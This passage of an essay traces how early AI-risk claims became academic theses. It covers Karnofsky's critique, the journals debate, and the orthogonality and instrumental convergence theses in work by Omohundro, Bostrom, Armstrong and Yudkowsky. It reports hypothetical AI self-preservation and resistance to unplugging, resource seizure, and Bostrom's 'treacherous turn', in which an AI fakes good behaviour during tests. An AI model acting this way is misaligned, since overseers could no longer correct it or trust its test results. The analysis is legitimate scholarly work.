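In May Karnofsky talked to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, and the two edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in "double digits" and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, who would hardly wait for a better time to look for a cure. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually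 happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off. Goertzel had complained about missing steps in an argument, which a careful writer can supply. Amodei's objection is harder to answer, because supplying the steps doesn't help if the argument uses the wrong concepts.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, called the institute's case "both wrong and poorly argued" and said it was too vague for anyone to rebut tightly. He had three main objections:

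- An AI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky expected general AI to be usable as a tool, which would be much safer.
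- The institute's scenario needed many separate things to be true. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the first of these figures, so his numbers were no better founded than the ones he was criticising. His objection about tools was stronger. People had often cited Omohundro's 2008 paper to him as support for the claim that AIs would have certain goals, but he found that it defines an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. A 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on AIs that only answer questions seemed to him to make the same assumption. Both papers were more academic than anything on Yudkowsky's blog, but neither argued for the premise that the critic disputed.

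Karnofsky also thought that if the institute had argued its enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. He advised donors that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it, but he offered to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, largely conceded. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or wrong but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Until September 2011, a newcomer who wanted the basics could choose between Yudkowsky's blog essays, which ran to more than a million words, and his chapter for Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser said the institute had more peer-reviewed publications coming out in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined, and that he was developing a dozen papers himself. He had also begun a public exchange with Goertzel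 that January. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with their points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

### The argument over journals

Muehlhauser had argued in early 2011, shortly before he joined the institute as an intern, that it should publish in journals. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and thought it hadn't caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in 2001. He blamed this partly on the institute, which had published nothing in established peer-reviewed journals. He argued that doing so would make the institute look less like a cult, save its staff from answering the same elementary questions repeatedly, and attract criticism, some of it useful.

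Muehlhauser advised finding out what philosophers already called a thing before inventing a name for it. Yudkowsky's "volition", for example, was close to what they call informed desire. Muehlhauser also thought that "extrapolating" a person's volition was ambiguous, because it ran together two processes that philosophers keep apart. Fred, who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box, would change his instrumental goal if he knew where the diamond was. If he grew wiser and stopped caring about diamonds, his final goal would change. The ambiguity matters because an AI that acts on the first kind of change gets Fred his diamond, while one that acts on the second may give him something he has never asked for.

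Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He asked whether someone who published an idea in a philosophy journal would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it. The readers he cared about were the general public and competent AGI researchers. He said that only he and his colleague Carl Shulman could write such papers, and Yudkowsky was busy with a book.

Muehlhauser soon posted the opposing case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), which lists the time, money and expertise that a journal article takes, and journals' bias against novelty. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have had more influence, and that it was easier to work with established academics and influence them, as Shulman was doing. In the comments, one reader put the average wait for publication at well over a year. Another defended peer review because it keeps authors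 from making unreasonable claims or reviewing earlier work selectively. A third suggested that the institute leave journal publishing to FHI.

There was already some evidence that writing on AI risk could influence academic philosophy. A commenter had just read a Rutgers philosophy dissertation on how to act when you are unsure what is right. It discussed strategies that help with a wide range of goals and credited *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration, alongside Mill and Rawls.

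The worry that journals restrict what an author can say came up again in 2012. Muehlhauser agreed that they did, but answered that the institute put only certain things into papers and did most of its thinking elsewhere. He added that if a journal demanded weeks of pointless revision, the institute could go to another one, since nobody there needed the publication to keep a job. So when a strong claim from the early texts is missing from a later paper, its authors may have given it up or kept it for another audience.

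### Four motives

People wanted an academic version for different reasons, and each reason would have led to a different text. Goertzel wanted clarity, which would have required a writer to state every premise and how likely it was. The conclusion could still have been as alarming as before.

Authors who seek credibility through peer review have good reason to weaken their claims, adopt the referees' vocabulary and cut whatever the referees might reject, probably starting with claims about likelihood. Muehlhauser was open about wanting prestige, though he also thought that writing papers would force the institute to be clearer.

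He also wanted recruits. The first reason he gave for publishing papers in 2012 was to interest smart people whom cheaper methods didn't reach. He later realised that he hadn't thought to include producing original research among his reasons. Capable recruits need an interesting unsolved problem, and a paper can supply one without establishing how probable disaster is.

Donors need nearly the opposite. Karnofsky already accepted that AI could be catastrophic, so a careful proof of that would not have changed his view. He needed reasons to think that this particular group could reduce the risk. A text written for him would need a track record and estimates, and the estimates are the part a referee would be most likely to cut.

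### Leaving it to Bostrom

The critics did not prompt the academic work. Bostrom began his book in 2009, before Goertzel's post, and his paper with the two theses came out in the same month as Karnofsky's criticisms. FHI also had its own reasons to write for academics. But the requests show what readers hoped a formal version would contain, and they made it easier for the institute to let somebody else write it.

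In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) described "expository research" as organising ideas previously available only in conversation or in places like mailing-list archives. It gave much of Bostrom's forthcoming book as an example. MIRI decided to do little of this work itself that year, partly because of Bostrom's book, and concentrated on technical problems. According to Open Philanthropy's (2013) record of a strategy conversation that October, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

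MIRI still contributed to the academic version. Its staff spent more than 100 hours in 2013 giving Bostrom feedback on drafts of *Superintelligence*, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014).

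## How the claims changed when they became theses

Goertzel couldn't find an official version of the Singularity Institute's central claim, so he had to word it himself. Between 2007 and 2014, a computer scientist and three academics in philosophy departments published versions that a critic could quote. Most of these are weaker than what Yudkowsky had written, though a few are surprisingly strong. Sometimes an author makes the same claim at two or three strengths within a few pages.

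### Drives and defeaters

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) set out to show that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He made a broad claim about drives that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A few lines later he was more careful, writing that "almost all systems" will protect their goals from modification, but that a few exceptional ones will want to change them.

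He explained the steps in a ten-minute talk that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence. It also has a reason to get rid of inconsistencies. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it could keep paying to travel in circles without ever ending up better off by its own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent is open to losses like this unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

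Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and repair such faults in itself, whoever had built it. It would then protect its utility function, resist destruction and gather resources, because more resources help with "almost all goals". His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless somebody designed it very carefully, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

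The condition "unless explicitly counteracted" hardly weakens Omohundro's claim about self-improvement, because he thought that drive would be nearly impossible to counteract. If engineers denied a system access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it something like nausea at the thought of changing itself, it might build a second program to do the work instead. He thought it better to accept self-improvement and give such systems human values. How much the condition weakens his claims about resources and self-protection depends on how well careful design works.

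Omohundro had softened his wording by 2013. Although his paper that year was titled *Rational agents have universal drives*, it states that "most goals" require resources and that the resulting subgoals appear in "a wide variety of systems" (Omohundro, 2013).

The philosopher David Chalmers worked on a different part of the early case, the intelligence explosion, after the institute invited him to speak at its Singularity Summit in 2009. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argued in three steps that there will be AI of at least human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then superintelligence. He qualified each step with a timescale (centuries for the first, decades for each of the others) and with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a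 nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He kept the definition narrow because "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would be nearly trivial. He thought lack of motivation and active prevention were the most likely defeaters, and he did not claim that they would be absent. But he did not add "absent defeaters" to his claim about danger. If a powerful AI ever has the wrong values, he wrote, "we can expect disaster" by the standard of our own values, and he counted an AI that was merely neutral about human existence as having the wrong ones. For a fuller treatment of AI values, he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*.

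### "In principle" and "more or less"

In his 2012 paper Bostrom set aside whether superintelligence would arrive and asked what it would want. He worded the orthogonality thesis twice. First he called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Imagine a graph with intelligence along the bottom and every possible final goal up the side. Nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist. He then put the claim in other words, and each part of the second wording needs some explanation:

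- "more or less any level of intelligence": Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers hold that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Bostrom took no position on whether this man is irrational. He could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis needs.
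- "could in principle be combined with": The combination has to be logically possible. Nobody has to know how to build it, and nobody has to want to.
- "more or less any final goal": A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. It may also need a certain amount of processing power before a goal can guide its decisions at all. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for very long.

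Defining intelligence narrowly makes the thesis much easier to defend. A philosopher might believe that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. Bostrom can accept this and reply that a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He also doesn't have to adopt David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. It would be enough for an agent to have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

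The thesis keeps nearly all of the early claim that AI will not automatically be kind, because that was already a claim about what is possible. People may hear it as the stronger claim that AI will automatically be unkind, which the thesis does not support. The thesis allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as readily as one devoted to paperclips.

In 2004 Yudkowsky called designing a framework for a safe goal the hardest of his three problems. Bostrom's paper gives this practical difficulty little attention. The footnote about practical ease leaves the question open and cites work by Daniel Dewey and Yudkowsky. It covers "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal", so the difficulty may not be limited to safe goals. If it is hard to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, a team that wanted paperclips might not get them either.

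### Reasons in place of drives

The instrumental convergence thesis is a single long sentence with a limit in nearly every clause.

| Bostrom's words, in order | What the clause does |
|---|---|
| "Several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent" | Limits the thesis to certain goals. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. |
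| "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" | Gives the agent a reason to pursue them, which other reasons may outweigh. |
| "for a wide range of final goals" | Allows goals for which they are useless. |
| "and a wide range of situations" | Allows situations in which they don't pay, even for an agent with a suitable goal. |
| "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" | Moves from having a reason to acting on it. An intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its reasons. |
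| "by many intelligent agents" | Gives no proportion. |

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would call this a drive. Calling it a reason instead also changes the claim a little, because a reason may not apply in every case, whereas a drive is present until somebody counteracts it.

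Bostrom also left out Omohundro's step from inconsistency to perfect economic rationality. A clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom thought this was not a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves some mental effort.

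Most of the five goals have exceptions. A program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. Better technology may not serve everyone's goals, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

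Of the five, protecting one's final goals may matter most to the early case, because Yudkowsky had claimed in 2008 that a self-improving AI's values would at some point become fixed forever. Bostrom listed four reasons why an agent might deliberately change them:

- **Social signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals and don't trust it to keep its promises, it will miss out on good deals. It could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them check.
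- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may change them to please or to frustrate those others.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may want to become the kind of agent that values compassion.
- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up so much room, and so rarely affect a decision, that the agent is better off deleting it.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro had mentioned three exceptions, which he called "odd cases": a self-referential utility function, storage, and making a credible threat of revenge by coming to value revenge for its own sake. He credited the third to Carl Shulman. Bostrom's list overlaps heavily with these, but he treated such changes in values as more ordinary. He pointed out that people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children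 now.

The exceptions matter more when there are many powerful agents. Signalling and social preferences depend on someone else's opinion making a difference, so they would rarely influence an AI that had no rivals and nothing to gain from people. But if there were many comparable AIs that could read one another's goals, the values of any one of them might be negotiable.

### Bolder outside the theses

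Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis refers to "many" agents, but his lead-in to it refers to "almost any" agent. In the abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate ones, without the word "likely". The abstract is the most certain of the three versions and the lead-in covers the most agents, so it isn't obvious which of those two is bolder.

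Bostrom also qualifies his claim about simple goals. Early in the paper he writes that it "would be easier" to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, and only in the conclusion does he add "probably". His discussion of resources is bolder than either thesis. He writes that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to seek unlimited resources, and that it would probably send self-replicating probes in all directions until the expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach.

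A version of Yudkowsky's line about atoms appears in a footnote, where Bostrom says that humans might be threats to an AI agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". He also writes that if an agent with the pointless goal of calculating digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". But this claim is conditional, and he doesn't estimate how often the condition would hold.

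Perhaps Bostrom believed the lead-in but thought he could defend only the thesis in fourteen pages. Or he may have been less careful in his informal statements.

### Armstrong's exceptions

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defended the orthogonality thesis after admitting that "taken literally" it is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, will not remain efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient in the first place. Other goals are too unwieldy for an agent to function, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time.

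His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents "can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are "of feasible complexity" and "do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". He dropped "any level of intelligence" because one can always make an agent stupider, so only the upper end is in doubt. He also did not try to show that intelligence and goals can "freely vary" in the sense that an agent could move from one combination to another. He didn't think he could prove even this thesis for machines that people could build, so for those he argued for the weaker claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have", with the same exceptions. He thought this weaker claim kept nearly all the practical implications.

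Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs impossible amounts of computing power and pursues whatever reward signal it receives, and then moves to AIs that might be built. For AIs of about human level, he starts with the range of human goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and looks for ways to widen it. Someone with a gun to his head may work hard at almost any task, and a programmer could combine the gunman and the hostage in one program. For superintelligence, he uses an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with a given goal could ask the oracle which action would best achieve it, and the two together would be a superintelligence with that goal.

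Another of Armstrong's arguments for the orthogonality thesis is in tension with the early case for AI risk. He suggested that a committee of human-level AIs could oversee a superintelligence and make it serve any goal, so anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that the superintelligence could always trick its overseers. The Singularity Institute had warned of much the same deception in its 2010 overview. Armstrong conceded that the committee would fail against a "fantastically superhuman" machine. The thesis has other support, but people who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence can't use this argument for it.

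Stuart Armstrong distinguished two views that oppose the orthogonality thesis. According to Convergence, every superintelligence that humans design would have one of a small set of goals. According to Incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. Armstrong thought Convergence very unlikely, because it would have to hold even for designers who knew about it and tried everything to avoid it. If designers miss the goals they aim for, he argued, accidents should produce a wider variety of goals. His argument works less well against Incompleteness, although *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* goes slightly too far in saying that he argues only against Convergence, the stronger view.

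If no designer could give a machine certain goals (incompleteness), orthogonality would be false for machines that people could build. This would be reassuring only if those goals were the dangerous ones. If they included kindness to humans, the outlook would be worse than if orthogonality were true.

Armstrong thought the orthogonality thesis's relevance to designers was "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence guarantees nothing about goals. Real teams will aim at particular goals with particular methods, and the thesis doesn't predict what they will get.

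### The strong form

Armstrong narrowed the orthogonality thesis, but Yudkowsky made it stronger in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an undated entry on the online reference site Arbital that he wrote after Bostrom had published the thesis. In its weak form, for any goal that isn't computationally hopeless, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In its strong form, such an agent needs no complications beyond those of the goal itself.

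Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special trouble, and they wouldn't forget to eat. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can do the same reasoning, so he concludes that it can be at least as good at making them. Orthogonality doesn't cover goals that no payment would help anyone achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

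The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose a machine could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and this blind spot also made it a worse planner. The paperclip machine would still be possible, but a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would outperform it. Machines with sensible goals would then have an advantage over machines with pointless ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The strong form rules out that advantage. Bostrom's wording mostly leaves the matter open, since "in principle" allows for an agent that needs extra machinery to reach a given level of intelligence.

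Even the strong form is a claim about how the finished machine thinks, not about how likely particular goals are. A particular team with a particular method might find some goals much harder to produce than others. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so nobody could easily rework it to want large diamonds in the outside world. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also separates the thesis from the question of which goals are easy to instil. The book makes a separate and much gloomier argument about that question.

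### Some minds and all minds

Both forms require only that at least one suitable agent is possible, so the enormous number of possible minds supports them. Yudkowsky repeats his 2008 argument in the Arbital entry, with minds of a million bits instead of a trillion, and admits that it is "an exceptionally generic sort of argument", because it would work for any property a mind might have.

The argument makes sweeping claims about drives hard to defend. "Every advanced AI will seek resources" is false if even one of two to the millionth power possible designs lacks that drive. If just one design in a trillion lacked it, there would be about two to the 999,960th power exceptions. Anyone who cites the number of possible minds against "every highly intelligent mind is kind" needs more than intuition to support "every highly intelligent mind wants resources".

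Omohundro did have something better, the theorem about utility functions, but it puts no limit on what an agent's utility function can reward. An agent could place a high value on owning nothing and still be consistent.

Bostrom's qualifiers fix this problem, because a claim about "many" agents or "a wide range" of goals can be true however many exceptions there are. In the example above, all but a trillionth of designs would still have the drive. But the qualified claim is harder to turn into a forecast. "A wide range" could mean nearly all goals or a modest share of them. Determining which would require a way to count goals, or to weight them by how likely people are to build machines that have them, and the 2012 paper doesn't provide one.

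### What had no thesis in 2012

Bostrom's paper has no thesis for three parts of the early case, including the speed of takeoff and the fragility of human value. On takeoff, he mentions that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, but only as a special case in which an agent would value greater intelligence very highly. The fragility of human value is the idea that leaving out a small part of what people care about could ruin the result. He comes closest to this idea in the footnote about practical ease and the comparison with the pi-calculator.

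The third is what anyone should do. Yudkowsky had wanted a careful group to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. Bostrom ended with a warning against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence well behaved, since a machine that cooperates because it pays will stop when it no longer does. He didn't recommend that anyone build a superintelligence first, or that people refrain from building one. (MIRI worded theses of its own in 2013, including some on matters that he had left out.)

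Together, the two theses don't imply that disaster will happen. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal and would probably seek resources, other superintelligences might limit its power, or its builders might have given it a goal that people find acceptable.

### Putting the argument together again

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to most of what had been missing. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, divides it into three parts, on paths, dangers and strategies, following its subtitle. The theses are in chapter 7, in the part on dangers. The philosopher John Danaher quotes the new wording of the orthogonality thesis in his blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). Bostrom had cut "axes along which possible agents can freely vary" and kept the restatement, with "in principle" and both uses of "more or less". Danaher found little difference between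 the arguments in the book and those in the paper.

The new work is in chapter 8, under the title "Is the default outcome doom?". Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can shape the future of life from Earth as it likes.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, its final goals could easily be quite unlike human ones.
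3. By the instrumental convergence thesis, it would likely have reasons to go on acquiring resources without limit.
4. Humans consist of useful atoms and depend on many other resources to survive.
5. So humanity could easily become extinct.

The step about a decisive advantage (1) addresses a condition that the 2012 paper had left open. Bostrom had limited his boldest passage about resources to a superintelligence without significant rivals, and the book argues that the first one might have none. The limit is now a premise supported by earlier chapters. Speed matters again here, since a lead of a few months gives a much bigger advantage in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If several projects advanced at about the same rate, the argument would lose this premise, but both theses could still be true.

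The step about goals (2) uses "could easily", where the orthogonality thesis uses "could in principle". The thesis can't justify the stronger wording, so the step needs other support, such as the claim that pointless goals are easier to build, or the chapter's examples of sensible-sounding goals that go wrong. In one example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2004 example of tiny smiley faces, and it helps make up for the missing thesis on fragile values.

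Bostrom expected readers to object that developers would test an AI before releasing it. He replied that good behaviour during a test is itself a convergent instrumental goal. An unfriendly AI that is clever enough will see that it does better by acting friendly until humans can no longer stop it, and he called the moment when it stops pretending a treacherous turn. In terms of probability:

odds of friendly after a pass = odds before × P(pass if friendly) ÷ P(pass if unfriendly)

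If every unfriendly AI can fake friendliness, friendly and unfriendly AIs both pass with probability close to 1, and the developers learn nothing from the test. If half the unfriendly ones fail, a pass doubles the odds that the AI is friendly. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said only that tests provide no guarantee. Bostrom made the stronger claim that tests might provide almost no evidence, but his argument applies only to AIs that understand they are being tested and can plan around it.

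The conclusion is milder than the chapter title suggests. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), Gregor Betz, a philosopher who mapped the book's premises, states it as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of a superintelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the default case did not include the qualifier "plausible". In Betz's map, the conclusion leads to the recommendation that people develop methods for designing a superintelligence's values. Physical or informational limits would be unreliable, because a superintelligence would probably find ways around them that humans had missed. The institute had been saying something close to this about Friendly AI since 2004.

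### Three claims side by side

The table shows how the wording of three early claims changed.

| Claim and text | Quantity | Modality | Condition | Attached action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI will not be kind automatically** | | | | |
| Yudkowsky 2008 | Some minds, with almost any property | Can exist | The property is logically consistent | Don't generalise about all minds |
| Bostrom 2012 | More or less any goal | Could in principle | Memory and self-modification allow it | Don't assume that it shares human values |
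| Armstrong 2013 | More or less any goal, at high intelligence | Can exist | The goal is feasible and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence | Work carefully on the goals |
| **AI will take resources** | | | | |
| Yudkowsky 2006 | "The AI" | "Can use" your atoms | It can rearrange matter on a huge scale | Make the first one Friendly |
| Omohundro 2008 | Any design | Will | Nobody explicitly counteracts it | Design with great care |
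| Bostrom 2012 | Many agents, a wide range of goals | Likely | No rivals, for unlimited acquisition | Don't rely on instrumental reasons for safety |
| **The default outcome is disaster** | | | | |
| Yudkowsky 2008 | The default case | Is | A FOOM, and builders with shallow insights | Build on deep insight |
| Bostrom 2012 | No thesis | | | |
| *Superintelligence* 2014 | The first superintelligence | May, could easily, would likely | A decisive advantage | Find a way to choose its values |

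The claim about resources changed the most between 2008 and 2012, and the stronger 2008 version was Omohundro's, not the institute's. Yudkowsky's line about atoms had always said only that an AI "can" use them for something else. The change to the claim about kindness excluded only some odd cases that nobody had been worried about. Critics had objected most to the default claim, which neither of Bostrom's theses included. It returned in 2014 as the conclusion of an argument with separate premises, which is roughly what Goertzel had asked for.

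Even careful readers, however, can drop some of the later wording's qualifications. Betz's outline, written to make the book's logic explicit, applies the instrumental convergence thesis to "all superintelligent systems, no matter what their final goals". Betz kept Bostrom's "likely" but omitted "many" and "a wide range", so his version is nearly as broad as Omohundro's from 2008.

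## First view: the theses kept what could be defended

Yudkowsky soon gave up his early belief that a more intelligent machine would be more moral, but many others have held it since, and the orthogonality thesis is a short answer to them. In a note at the top of a draft paper, Armstrong wrote that he was arguing against the instinctive belief that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". He aimed the paper mainly at philosophers and said it would succeed if it forced them to argue for this belief instead of assuming it.

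Anyone who thinks the academic restatement was an improvement can start from this modest aim. The early texts often claimed much more, and their writers then had to defend the additional claims.

### One exception is enough

Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. The objector claims that every sufficiently intelligent machine must have good goals.
2. A claim that something must be so is false if a single exception is possible.
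3. A highly intelligent machine could have more or less any final goal, including bad ones such as turning everything into paperclips.
4. So an exception is possible, and the objector's claim is false.
5. So nobody can count on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

Bostrom's qualifiers do not weaken the argument, because it works however unlikely the paperclip machine is. If he had written that bad goals were likely, opponents could have asked for his evidence, and a poor answer would have made the original objection seem to stand.

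The two sides must mean the same kind of possibility. If the objector says only that every superintelligence people could actually build would be good, a bad one that is only logically possible doesn't refute this. That is why Armstrong went on from theoretical agents to ones that people might build.

Armstrong also spelled out what someone who denies even the theoretical version has to believe. There would have to be some goal that no efficient program in the real world could pursue. If a human society badly wanted a program with that goal, and had a million years and huge resources, it would have to fail. So would every alien society, every scheme of training by reward and every course of evolution. He thought the word "intelligent" made the objection sound better than it was. People find it plausible that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient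 algorithms" would end up doing the same task. He quoted an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. (This is a little unfair, since a chess computer knows nothing about hunger and a superintelligence would.)

Recent papers still use the thesis in this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), it means roughly that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses it against the view that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data, arguing that if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false. That conditional is correct, but people who hold the view can accept it and conclude that orthogonality is false, so the thesis needs independent support.

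The thesis also contradicts the pessimistic view that every AI must end up caring only about its own survival, just as it contradicts the view that every AI must end up kind. According to Arbital, it matters for policy because it supports the claims that people can build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

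A more careful objector can give a reason why intelligence should bring goodness. John Danaher (2012) set out the reasoning in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*. On this argument, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and an agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them. Those beliefs forbid certain goals, so more intelligent agents are less likely to have them.

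David Hume would have rejected the claim about motivation, since he thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. You can believe that there is water in the fridge and stay in your chair if you aren't thirsty. If Hume was right, the objection fails at once. But some philosophers think he was wrong, and a thesis that depended on his theory would be no more secure than the theory. Bostrom therefore described three ways in which orthogonality could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

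- The machine may have an overriding desire, say for paperclips.
- High intelligence may not require the machine to acquire the motivating beliefs in the first place.
- The machine may be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

Danaher was unpersuaded. He thought a moral belief would be hard to outweigh because it would give an agent a decisive reason to act, and that good planning surely required accurate beliefs. He called the suggestion about alien machines little more than a restatement of the thesis, because Bostrom adds the condition that somebody could give such a machine any goal.

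He seems right about the alien machines. His point about planning is weaker, because a planner needs accurate beliefs only about things that affect its plans. A paperclip machine that takes people's steel has to know how steel bends and how people will react, including that they will call the theft wrong. Whether the theft really is wrong makes no difference to the number of paperclips. As for decisive reasons, people often do things they sincerely believe they have decisive reason not to do. Bostrom needs only one of the three to describe a possible machine, and the overriding desire looks like a good candidate.

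### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Bostrom used Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays as an example of a superb planner who may still be irrational. Danaher called this a "dubious definitional game". He suspected that anyone very skilled at planning could not keep up such an attitude.

He has a point about this particular man. On Sunday the man would pay a small fee to swap a slightly painful injection on Monday for an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday. On Tuesday he minds pain as much as anybody, so he would pay a great deal to swap the operation for a slightly painful injection on Wednesday. He has then paid twice to get the same injection two days late. A good planner would foresee this. But a paperclip machine wants the same thing every day, so nobody can exploit it in this way. The distinction between planning well and wanting sensible things therefore applies better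 to the machine than to the man.

Bostrom also had a practical reason for his narrow definition. He wanted to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality could still strongly influence the world. Arbital gives the example of Dyson spheres, huge structures that collect the energy of a star. If a machine can build those, refusing to call it intelligent won't make it less powerful. If building them turned out to require the faculty that the machine lacks, the objector would be right, but that is a question about how minds work, which the definition can't settle.

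### What readers could now find

Danaher published his post in April 2012, a month before Bostrom's paper appeared in its journal issue. Bostrom's two theses, which Goertzel had lacked, let Danaher see that the argument for danger needed a third, which he called the Unfriendliness Thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate goals are unfriendly to humans, and because agents with different final goals share them, even a superintelligence with a seemingly benign final goal can do unfriendly things. Bostrom had not stated this separately, but it could be false even if both of his theses were true, for instance if machines could get all the resources they wanted without hurting anyone.

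Danaher also noticed that this conclusion relies more on instrumental convergence than on orthogonality. Even if all superintelligences ended up with similar final goals, they would usually still want resources. Much would then depend on what those goals were. He thought friendliness might be guaranteed if they came from true moral beliefs, but "all bets are off" if the machines became nihilists and concluded that nothing was worth pursuing for its own sake.

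Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examined the two theses together. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested them from four directions:

- final goals that refer to themselves and lead to contradictions
- a challenge from physics, which he took from Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, that guaranteeing a good future may be even harder than it looks if everything is just an arrangement of particles
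- moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks
- human motivation, which is too messy to fit the theory neatly

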